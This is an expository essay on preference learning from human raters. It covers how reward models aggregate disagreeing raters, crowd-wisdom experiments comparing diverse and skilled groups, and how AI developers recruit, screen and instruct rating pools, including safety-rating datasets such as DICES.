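Answer A beats each of the others in a direct vote, but B has the highest average win rate because nobody prefers C to it. If the developer samples the three pairs equally often and fits a single Bradley–Terry reward model, B gets a reward of about 1.55, A about 1.24 and C zero. Those rewards imply that 42% of raters choose A over B, but 60% do. No set of three rewards can reproduce the table, and the best fit ranks B first even though most raters prefer A to B.

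If a share p of raters belongs to the first camp, A's average is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A has the higher average when p exceeds two-thirds. With 70% of raters in the first camp, A averages 70% and B averages 65%.

The make-up of the pool decides the result in this example, and no rater has made an error that a better or more varied pool would cancel. In a population split 70 to 30, a representative pool puts A first, but a pool with equal numbers from each group puts B first, by 75% to 50%. Oversampling a minority can help a pool catch mistakes, but here it only shifts the result towards what that minority wants, so a developer would need to justify it on grounds of fairness.

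Chance also matters in small pools. If the population is split 60 to 40 and a developer draws ten raters at random to judge every pair, there is a 38% chance that at least seven come from the first camp, which reverses the order of A and B. With 100 raters, the chance of a reversal is about 9%. Adding raters makes the result reflect the population more accurately, but it can't make the result more correct in any other sense.

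B is a defensible answer. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters put A last, and a committee might well choose B for that reason. Scoring options by how often they beat the alternatives is a respectable voting rule called the Borda count. The problem is that developers who fit a reward model seldom set out to choose a voting rule.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell first showed that ordinary preference learning follows this rule. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as which camp a rater belongs to. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adapts the result to direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model. With enough data, this method ranks answers by the probability that a random rater prefers each one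 to a random alternative.

"A random alternative" means one drawn from whatever answers the developer happened to sample. In the 60–40 example, suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison from the same source, which produces A and B equally often. B ranks first if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers, and A ranks first if C makes up less. The order of A and B therefore depends on how often the source produces C, even though C is nobody's favourite.

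Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater, in which raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. A change this small was enough because those two were almost level to begin with. But the effect remains however many comparisons the developer collects.

A single reward can favour a bland compromise. In one example, one type of rater strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Medium summaries rank first because raters choose them over either alternative 50.3% of the time. If the developer averaged the strength of everyone's preferences, long and short would tie for first and medium would come last.

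Shirali and colleagues take this average as the proper target. They prove that, under weak technical assumptions, only a weighted average of the types' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the observed choices. Weighting each person equally is then the natural option. They also point out that nobody can learn the average from anonymous comparisons.

Two pools of raters can produce the same overall split of choices even when their average rewards favour different answers. In one invented pool, every rater favours A by a reward difference of 1, so each chooses it about 73% of the time. In another, 73% of raters favour A by 5 and 27% favour B by 20. These raters almost always choose their favourite, so A again wins about 73% of the comparisons. But the average reward favours A by 1 in the first pool and B by 1.75 in the second.

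Knowing a little about who made which choice helps. Shirali and colleagues can correct part of the error if the dataset links each comparison to one other comparison by the same rater. If every type of rater judges every pair, a direct method can find the right target, but they prove that any direct method guaranteed to do so must discard all the comparisons on which the types disagree. Training separate reward models avoids this limit but takes more resources.

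The average is open to challenge as a target, though. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a large difference in reward means that a rater chooses consistently, which isn't the same as caring a lot. Someone might pick British spelling over American every time and hardly mind which a chatbot uses. Another person might hesitate between two replies about a dying parent because both matter so much. An average of fitted rewards would give the first person more influence.

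### Keeping more than one standard

Another response is to replace the single reward with a set of weighted reward functions, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the 60–40 example, two functions are enough. One ranks the answers A, B, C, with a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A, with a weight of 0.4. Together they reproduce every figure in the table, which one reward couldn't do.

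Real pools contain many more than two rankings, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of functions can come close to perfect calibration. They measure the error as the average squared gap between the functions' weight and the raters' share. The number of functions needed for a given error grows no faster than one divided by that error, whatever the size of the population. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even for a single prompt, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

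Halpern and colleagues' method needs no information about who the raters are, but as a result it can't distinguish between some pools with different preferences. Suppose half of one pool ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second pool, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every comparison in both pools splits evenly, so the data are identical, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first pool and A in the second. A developer looking for a compromise would want to know which pool produced the data. Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true mixture and aim only for one that matches the recorded shares.

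The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward function. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, merging the answers into one, letting each user pick a model, or choosing a model at random with probability proportional to its weight. Letting users pick gives the 40% minority the answers they want, but if the developer merges the answers, somebody must again decide what a good merger looks like.

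### Facts, wording or values

A defender of varied pools can reply that much of this disagreement is about the effects of policies rather than about values. Two people who want the same thing may favour different policies because they expect different effects, and Stich agrees that at least one of them must then be wrong. He thinks the diversity-trumps-ability result can still hold if such errors are small and people correct them as they talk.

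Ambiguous instructions may also cause disagreement. Coyne quotes instructions that told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take that to mean applying company policy, their own sense of harm, or their guess at the community's. Raters with identical values could therefore give different answers, and Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

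The reply is somewhat persuasive, and it matters whether raters disagree because some are mistaken or because their values differ, since the remedies conflict. Suppose 90% of raters prefer an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction. If a developer mistakes this for a difference in values, builds a calibrated set of reward functions and picks among them at random, the chatbot will give the dangerous answer nine times in ten. The opposite mistake would be to treat 40% of a population as confused because they like short summaries.

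A developer can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. To test for a factual dispute, the developer can give raters the missing information and ask them to judge the pair again in private. Raters who learn about the drug interaction should switch to the safer reply. They might also switch out of deference to whoever supplied the information, so some raters should get an irrelevant note that sounds equally expert. If just as many raters switch after reading the irrelevant note, the switches after the real information are not evidence of a factual mistake.

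Researchers can test whether a dispute is about wording by replacing the vague question of which summary is better with narrower ones, such as which is more complete and which is quicker to read. If raters who had split evenly now agree that the long one is more complete and the short one quicker to read, they see the same things in the two summaries. Researchers can then tell all the raters that the summaries are for readers with one minute to spare. If the split over which is better disappears, the raters had been imagining different readers. If it persists, they probably weigh completeness and speed differently, and a clearer instruction will bring them to agree only if it tells them which weights to use.

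Consistency distinguishes raters who hold different standards from raters who are careless. A rater who values brevity should favour the shorter reply across many prompts and make the same choice when shown a pair again, while a rater who clicks at random will do neither. Checking this requires several judgements from each person and a record of who made them, information that anonymous preference data lack.

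Some disputes will remain unresolved after all these tests and won't fit neatly under facts or values. Stich's example is abortion. Two people may agree about when a fetus can feel pain, and hold the same moral principles, but still disagree about whether a fetus is the kind of thing that has rights. Neither more information nor a better-worded question would settle that. If a developer needs a chatbot to take a position on it, that position will depend largely on who is in the rater pool.

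## Experiments with human groups: diverse members against able members

Most experiments that compare diverse groups with able ones use tasks that researchers can score for accuracy, such as guessing the number of marbles in a jar. Researchers can't score people's positions on abortion this way. In these experiments, people answer alone, as most raters do, and the researchers combine their answers afterwards.

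### Marbles and coin tosses

*Swarm intelligence in humans: diversity can trump ability* (Krause, James and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which visitors to a science museum guessed how many marbles a jar contained. More than 2,000 people took part, according to the University of Bath's *Study finds that diversity can trump ability*, and the average guess of a random group with more than 40 members beat the top 25% of individual guesses.

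That result compares groups with individuals, so it can't show whether 40 random visitors would beat 40 good guessers. But Krause and colleagues also report that a group of poor performers can beat an equally large group of good performers, and that adding diversity can help more than adding expertise.

Suppose, for example, that the jar holds 500 marbles. Two good guessers say 420 and 440, so their average is 70 too low. Two poor guessers say 300 and 690, and their average is only 5 too low. The poor guessers' average is closer because their errors are on opposite sides of the truth and mostly cancel. To choose them in advance, an organiser would need to know that one tends to guess low and the other high. This invented example shows that poor guessers can beat good ones, but it gives little indication of how often to expect that.

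The marble task may also suit crowds unusually well. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. It took the median as the crowd's answer to numerical questions and the most popular choice as its answer to the rest. On average, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers.

On some questions, pooling people's answers makes the result worse. Jens Krause, who co-wrote the marble study, describes asking thousands of museum visitors how many heads in a row would be as unlikely as winning the German lottery, in an interview titled *Understanding how collective behaviour leads to collective intelligence or stupidity* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021). The answer is about 24, but most people said thousands or millions, and only about 20% came close.

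Most people get this question wrong, as with the drug interaction, so if all the wrong answers are too high, the median of nine visitors is near the truth only about 2% of the time. The mean is even less accurate, because a single answer of a million raises the average of nine people above 100,000. Adding varied visitors won't help with this question unless some of them understand probability.

Krause is now more cautious about group composition than the 2011 subtitle was. In the encyclopedia entry *Collective Intelligence*, Krause (2026) writes that the best size and make-up of expert groups is still debated, and that performance often, but not always, rises with diversity.

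### Averaging the few best judges

A recruiter who has people's past answers can choose a small group of the most accurate. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) tested this method in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*. Such a group is now often called a select crowd, after the title of their 2014 article. They ranked people by their accuracy on earlier questions, averaged the top few people's answers to the next question, and then updated the ranking. Each select crowd was therefore tested on a question that hadn't been used to choose it.

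They applied the method to two datasets. One held 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, which nearly 1,400 people made in laboratory studies. The other held about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the average individual's error, so lower is better. The figures for select crowds are averages over groups of two to ten.

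| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Best person in the last round | 88% | 85% |
| Best person over all earlier rounds | 75% | 90% |
| Select crowd, chosen on the last round | 66% | 74% |
| Select crowd, chosen on all earlier rounds | 58% | 76% |

Select crowds clearly beat the single best person in both collections. Their lead over the average of the full crowd was much smaller and depended on how much of each person's record was available. In the laboratory data, two people chosen on their whole record did about as well as the full crowd, and seven did better. When only the previous question was available, five people were needed to match the full crowd, and no select crowd beat it. Among the economists, the top three from the last round were enough to beat the full panel.

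On these tasks, ability was a better basis than random selection for choosing a small group. Hong and Page made the same comparison, between skilled and random groups of equal size. The average of a random subset is expected to be at least as far from the truth as the average of everyone, because random selection adds chance variation without removing any shared bias. A select crowd that matches the full crowd therefore does at least as well as random groups of its own size, and one that beats the full crowd also beats those groups.

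People who choose their own experts tend to pick too few. Mannes and colleagues had 80 students choose among 11 economists' interest-rate forecasts in 24 successive periods. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 chose the single economist 80% of the time. When they could choose any subset, they most often chose two economists. Always averaging the previous period's top two would have given an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.47 for the top three, 0.46 for the top six and 0.48 for all 11. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all 11.

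### Votes in a football game

Select crowds can also work with votes, which developers count when they turn raters' choices into a majority label. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, studied an online game in which people manage imaginary teams of real footballers from the English Premier League. Each week a manager names one of their players as captain, and that player's points count double. The researchers treated the choice of captain as a vote.

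They ranked 61,635 managers using only their results from earlier seasons. For each group size, they took the managers at the top of the ranking, found the group's most popular captain each week, and added up those captains' points over the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season.

The vote of all 61,635 managers earned about 280 points, and so did the vote of 30 or more managers picked at random. Every top-ranked group of up to 10,000 managers earned more than 300. Copying one randomly chosen manager would have earned 212 on average.

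The skilled managers also benefited greatly from voting together. Of the 10,000 highest-ranked, 93% scored fewer than 300 points with their own captains. Identical managers would gain nothing from a vote, so choosing for ability must have left some variety in the group, unlike in Hong and Page's theorem, where the best solvers are copies of one another.

Goldstein and colleagues use a simple model to show why a larger crowd can be less accurate even if everyone in it knows something. Managers choose independently between two players. The best manager is right 80% of the time, the 60th is right 59% of the time, and the rest approach 50% without reaching it. A majority vote is most accurate with 61 managers, when it is right more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 it is right only about 62% of the time, because the votes of managers who are barely better than a coin toss outweigh the others.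 In the real game, the loss from enlarging the crowd was much smaller.

The football data come from one season, and managers could name a captain only from their own 15 players, whom they had bought on a limited budget. But the groups are thousands of times larger than those in most laboratory studies, and the ranking used no information from the season being predicted.

### How far skill lasts

A select crowd works only if people who did well before tend to do well again. In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th in forecasting growth and 32nd in forecasting inflation.

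One forecaster's fall could be bad luck, but the table above gives a broader measure. It shows errors as a percentage of the average person's error, so if past accuracy predicted nothing, the previous best person would score 100%. In the laboratory data, the person who did best on the last question had an error of 88% on the next one, and the person who did best over all earlier questions had an error of 75%. Skill did persist, but a single question was a poor measure of it. For the economists, choosing by a longer record did not reduce the error.

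In the football game, managers' past rankings and number of seasons played explained 23% of the variation in their scores. Each tenth higher in the past rankings went with about 25 more points in the new season, and the top tenth gained more than 50. These are total points, which average over 1,700 per manager, not the captain points used to compare groups.

Real skill therefore persists more than success on Hong and Page's random ring, where a high score on one ring did not predict the score on the next. Past performance is still too unreliable for choosing one person. A group of several good performers will usually include some who were just lucky, but averaging the group's answers limits their effect on the result.

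In a thesis on 162 people's estimates, Yari Baars found that a group chosen on past performance did no better than the whole crowd. The sample is small, but the result fits the modest gains from selection that Mannes and colleagues found in the laboratory.

### Identity and correlated errors

Recruiters can observe age, gender or nationality much more easily than how someone thinks. A pool that is mixed in these ways makes its average more accurate only if the differences also lead people to make different errors. De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, identify three conditions for this:

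- Social identity must predict people's judgements.
- Its effect must be at least moderate in size.
- The social groups' average estimates must lie on opposite sides of the truth.

Suppose one group's estimates average 40 and another's average 60. If the truth is 50, a large crowd drawn equally from both gets it right, while a crowd from either group is off by 10. If the truth is 70, the two groups are off by 30 and 10, and the mixed crowd is off by 20, which is the average of their errors, so mixing hasn't helped. If the groups average 49 and 51, mixing can hardly help, however much individuals disagree within each group.

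Seven survey studies suggested that real tasks rarely meet all three conditions. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018) reports that participants completed nine tasks, including predicting the points in a football game and the votes for presidential candidates. The researchers averaged the answers of eight randomly selected people at a time and compared mixed crowds with homogeneous ones. Mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, typically by a very small margin.

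Baars measured the correlations between errors directly. Errors were not significantly less correlated in samples mixed on a single demographic characteristic than in homogeneous samples.

Football fans provide a recent example of the third condition. In *Goal-line oracles*, Madsen (2025) compared a crowd's predictions of how many goals Premier League teams would score with expected goals, a statistic based on the quality of each team's chances. The predictions were accurate on average, but the crowd overrated the six biggest clubs and underrated the others. Mixing fans by age or region would correct this only if some of those groups made the opposite mistake.

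*Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* (Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues, 2024) tested a much more extreme kind of similarity by having young twins in Israel estimate the number of sweets in nine jars. The first study had 316 participants and the second had 286, including 27 pairs who took part in both. Each twin answered alone, and the researchers then averaged each twin's guess with either the other twin's or an unrelated participant's.

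Unrelated pairs were more accurate than pairs of identical twins by 0.11 standard deviations in both studies. Pairs of non-identical twins did not differ reliably from unrelated pairs. In the first study, though, same-sex non-identical twins did worse than unrelated pairs by 0.06, which isn't far from the figure for identical twins. The contrast between the two kinds of twins is therefore less certain than the paper's title implies.

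The result for non-identical twins seems more useful for choosing raters. Two children of the same age who grew up in the same home made about as good a pair as two strangers. People can use little of what they learned growing up when they estimate sweets, so the result might differ for a question such as which words offend people in a particular community.

Identity diversity had a much larger effect in an experiment where people reacted to one another. Levine and colleagues randomly assigned people in South East Asia and North America to ethnically mixed or homogeneous groups that traded in an artificial property market. According to *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, participants sat together briefly beforehand but couldn't see one another while trading, and communicated only by buying and selling. Prices in the mixed markets matched true values 58% more closely,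 according to *Hidden figures*, and in the homogeneous markets even skilled traders often overpaid.

The proposed explanation is that people examine others' judgements less critically when they believe the others are like them. Raters who work separately miss the closer scrutiny that benefits mixed groups.

Contact within a homogeneous group isn't always harmful, either. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* tested networks in which people exchanged information only with members of their own political party, and found that the wisdom of crowds persisted despite partisan bias.

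### Giving people different methods

Researchers can also create functional diversity by telling people how to make a judgement. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) told some participants to reason carefully and take as long as they liked. They told others to follow their intuition, with seven seconds per question in the first experiment and ten in the second. A third group had unlimited time and no instructions about method. Keck and Tang then averaged answers from people who had used the same method, or from equal numbers of careful and intuitive judges.

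The table shows the average error of the largest crowds, which had 48, 31 and 30 members respectively.

| Task | Participants | All careful | All intuitive | No instructions | Half careful, half intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of historical events | 152 | 87.7 years | 82.0 years | 78.6 years | 52.3 years |
| Chances of World Cup results | 98 | 15.9 points | 14.3 points | 15.7 points | 10.5 points |
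| A person's weight from a photograph | 3,695 | 27.2 pounds | 33.5 pounds | 28.8 pounds | 19.8 pounds |

The mixed crowd did best all three times. The World Cup errors are the differences, in percentage points, between the forecasts and the probabilities implied by betting odds, but the mixed crowd also did best when Keck and Tang scored the forecasts against the actual results.

The photograph experiment comes closest to showing that diversity trumps ability in people. Careful judges were individually about eight pounds more accurate than intuitive ones. Yet replacing half of a crowd of careful judges with intuitive ones reduced the crowd's error by 7.4 pounds. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 13.6 pounds, so the gain could be much smaller.

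The two methods must often have erred in opposite directions. If the careful and intuitive crowds had always erred in the same direction, the mixed crowd's error would have been about halfway between theirs, at 30 pounds instead of 20.

In the other two experiments, Keck and Tang measured how closely people's errors were related. For the World Cup, the average correlation was 0.79 between two careful judges, 0.83 between two intuitive judges, and only 0.41 between a careful judge and an intuitive one. For historical dates, the correlations were 0.18, 0.07 and −0.03, in the same order. Demographic mixing had mostly failed, and Keck and Tang suggest that their approach succeeded because it changed how people made judgements, which demographic differences may often leave unchanged. They expect the benefit to disappear on tasks such as formal logic, where intuition may be too inaccurate to be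 worth adding.

More varied estimates can improve a crowd's average even when they add no new knowledge. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. Giving half the crowd a low number and the other half a high one pushed their opinions apart and reduced the crowd's collective error.

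### From estimates to preferences

Most of these gains come from averaging numbers, but a choice between two replies has no middle value. Suppose careful raters all pick the better reply in half of the comparisons and the worse one in the rest, while intuitive raters do the reverse. Each group is right half the time, and so is an evenly mixed crowd, which ties on every comparison and has to toss a coin. If the raters could give scores, equal and opposite errors would cancel. With votes, a mixed crowd gains only if the raters who are right on a comparison tend to agree with one another more than those who are wrong.

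Select crowds have worked with both averages and votes, which makes them easier to apply to rating. Choosing their members still requires a record of right and wrong answers, but for some rating tasks expert opinion can serve as the standard. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* reports that politically balanced crowds of laypeople can identify low-quality news sources nearly as accurately as professional fact-checkers. A developer could rank raters on such a task by how often they agree with the fact-checkers.

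Many preference ratings have no comparable standard, and using agreement with the majority as a substitute can badly skew the pool of raters. Suppose 60% of raters like short summaries and 40% like long ones. A developer who keeps the half of the pool that agrees most with the majority will keep only people who like short summaries.

Testing the ranking on a second batch of summaries wouldn't reveal the mistake. The same raters would rank highest again, because raters' tastes can persist just as their skill does.

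## Observations of rater pools: how raters are recruited, screened and instructed

Hong and Page's theorem assumes that a recruiter picks each group member independently, from one fixed distribution that gives every kind of solver some chance of being picked. Developers building a rater pool depart from these conditions. Their recruiting and screening leave out some kinds of people, and shared instructions and tools can make the remaining raters' mistakes more alike.

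### Who can be recruited

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Nineteen of them answered a demographic survey reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The data were over 96% English, so people who didn't read English well had almost no chance of joining, even if they might later use such a model.

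*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic recruited mainly through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and invited only workers in the United States with the site's "master" qualification. Anthropic had also tried MTurk's general and international workforce. Spot-checks suggested that their work was considerably worse, but Anthropic made no systematic comparison. About 20 prolific workers produced some 80% of the data. If those 20 contributed equally and very many people supplied the rest, individual tastes would influence the data about as much as in a pool of 31 equally active raters. The mix of workers also changed during the project.

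Datasets of safety ratings have similar gaps. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that gave both the raters' demographics and their countries. They sorted countries into cultural zones with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses survey answers to place each country on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. In one of the eight datasets, 97% of the raters came from a single zone. The recorded countries may also be unreliable, because raters with more than one nationality may report whichever earns the highest wages.

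AI models may not be able to replace the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues had four small models, including Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, predict how raters from four broad cultural groups would judge each item. On the only dataset tested that had ratings from all four groups, the models did not consistently do better than simply labeling every item unsafe. Larger models might do better.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise press reports that large AI companies hire raters through outside vendors, whose teams may share a region, a schedule and a set of rules. A developer that recruits this way is not drawing raters independently. Some annotation platforms have tens of thousands of workers. The press reports also describe low pay and insecure contracts, which probably affect who applies and who stays.

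Data companies also recruit specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, to judge answers in their own fields. Specialists should be more accurate individually, but their shared training may give them the same blind spots. In the image data that *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analyses, an average of 4.09 out of five safety experts gave the same rating. Demographic groups in the crowd agreed much less with one another. The experts may have agreed because they knew more about safety or because they applied the same guidelines.

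Less is known about how the leading developers choose raters now. Coyne, writing in 2026, relies mostly on papers from 2019 to 2024 and finds that technical reports often justify their choice of raters only partly or not at all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that public sources typically don't show whether the same people do safety labelling and preference ranking, or what material they saw beforehand.

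### Selecting for agreement

OpenAI tested applicants before hiring them. The applicants flagged sensitive content, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. OpenAI favoured people who agreed with its researchers on at least about 75% of the flags and comparisons, and whose replies averaged at least 6 out of 7. It treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively.

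A test of agreement selects for similarity more directly than Hong and Page's test of ability does, because it measures how closely an applicant resembles the researchers. An applicant who notices a flaw that the researchers missed scores lower than one who also misses it.

Suppose 60% of applicants agree with the researchers on 80% of comparisons, and the other 40% agree on 65%. Everyone takes a test of 100 comparisons with a pass mark of 75. About 91% of the first group pass but only about 2% of the second, so the second group shrinks from 40% of applicants to under 2% of those who pass. A team of 40 drawn from those who pass has about an even chance of including nobody from the second group. This is the intended result if that group disagreed out of carelessness, but if they disagreed because they notice different things, the developer has lost most of the functional diversity among its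 applicants.

Some researchers select raters even more strictly. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes teams that choose high-performing labellers, such as those with high agreement, as "super raters". These are probably the closest equivalent in rating practice to Hong and Page's group of the best performers.

OpenAI also tried to cover a range of perspectives by asking applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. It wanted a team that could together recognise such speech in many areas, but said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. Selecting raters this way resembles choosing solvers for coverage, as Grim and colleagues did in their simulations, except that OpenAI had to rely on applicants' self-assessments.

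The published figures provide no evidence that screening made OpenAI's team more uniform. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for unscreened raters from the same suppliers, although the two groups may have judged outputs of different difficulty.

OpenAI also split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The small gap suggests that the raters were largely interchangeable, but it isn't evidence about people OpenAI never recruited.

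Anthropic checked workers' writing rather than filtering them by agreement, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges. It mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of some 320 examples, which Anthropic called poor. But low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the workers were poor judges. If two people each choose the better answer 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 56.25% of comparisons and both wrong on 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%.

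Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. One would expect this if training averaged out some of the workers' individual errors, though Anthropic suspected that the sample of examples was poor.

Both projects combined raters' judgments mainly by training a reward model on them rather than by taking votes. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. At Anthropic, the worker talking to the model chose between its two replies. Other raters couldn't outvote a mistake in these comparisons, so any correction had to come from the reward model as it learned from many people's choices about different outputs.

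### Shared instructions and tools

OpenAI trained its raters, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. An answer there could change how the whole team judged a type of case, removing a mistake from everyone's ratings or giving everyone the same one.

OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this was part of the reason InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result accurately.

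Raters can also share a mistake that nobody taught them. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work, perhaps because links make a reply look well sourced to anyone who doesn't click them.

Coyne argues that Anthropic also diluted its workers' judgement with its own by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, a workplace chat service. In its account of how it collected the data, Anthropic says instead that the channel was for checking that pay was fair and letting workers report problems. It is therefore unclear how much the channel affected the workers' choices.

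*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) compares video labellers who started from the same AI model's labels with labellers who started from nothing. The table shows how much each group's labels varied.

| Measure of variation | With AI labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Where an event starts | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Where an event ends | 1.21 | 2.10 |
| Number of segments marked | 1.26 | 0.72 |
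| Which label people chose | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Normal or abnormal | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The AI labels made people agree more on when events began and ended, but hardly changed how varied their labels were. People with AI labels differed more in how many segments they marked than people without them.

A rater who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better might rely on it more than these people did. If many raters consult the same chatbot, it plays the role of the opinion leader in Karge's model, and its mistakes can make the majority wrong.

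### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters may also share an emotional state. Raters who spend long periods reading about abuse or suicide, with heavy workloads and little support, might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. They describe how to test this hypothesis but do not measure the effect.

Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in such a state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two replies. Ratings that would otherwise have split evenly between the two replies then split 53% to 47% in favour of the comforting one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12.

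Reinforcement learning can magnify that difference. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, it multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When λ is 0.1, the odds become about 3.3 times as high.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the three-point shift, even if they all judged independently. Correlation between their judgements would also reduce the benefit of a larger pool. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and judgements within a team have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters under the formula for correlated errors. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

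The evidence that rating work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, so it may not apply to people who rank ordinary chatbot replies. If distress does affect ratings, the most direct prediction is that a rater will prefer comforting replies more strongly after seeing more distressing material. Testing this would require a company's records of what each rater saw and chose. Ratings that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would be evidence against it.

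Outsiders can examine only the models. They could check whether a model is unusually comforting when users are distressed but not when users ask neutral questions. But the company may have intended this, so the pattern wouldn't show that the raters' state caused it.

### The DICES dataset

A single rating of an output doesn't show whether other people would agree with it. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item than the usual three to five. Each item is a conversation in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

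The DICES dataset has two parts. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations, which would take nearly 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes per conversation. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label, and kept 104. DICES-990 has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a separate pool of 173 raters in the United States and India, 13 of whom were later removed.

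In DICES-350, raters answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. Of the 36,400 ratings kept, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

The company's own safety experts also labelled these conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. Independent mistakes by raters would mostly cancel in a majority this large, so the two groups probably differed systematically. The experts may have noticed dangers that most people missed, or they may have been applying stricter rules, since they also write the rating guidelines.

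The result for a single conversation can depend heavily on who rates it. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% did, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, a majority of three Black raters would call it unsafe 78% of the time, and a majority of three White raters 30% of the time.

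Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual. Each group also had so few raters that a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

### How much demographic groups explain

Saakyan and colleagues first modelled each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's general strictness, the item's general severity and a remainder. They then added either the raters' demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) or their cultural zone, to estimate how much of the variation in strictness these explained across whole datasets. The table gives results for five of the eight datasets.

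| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot replies | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
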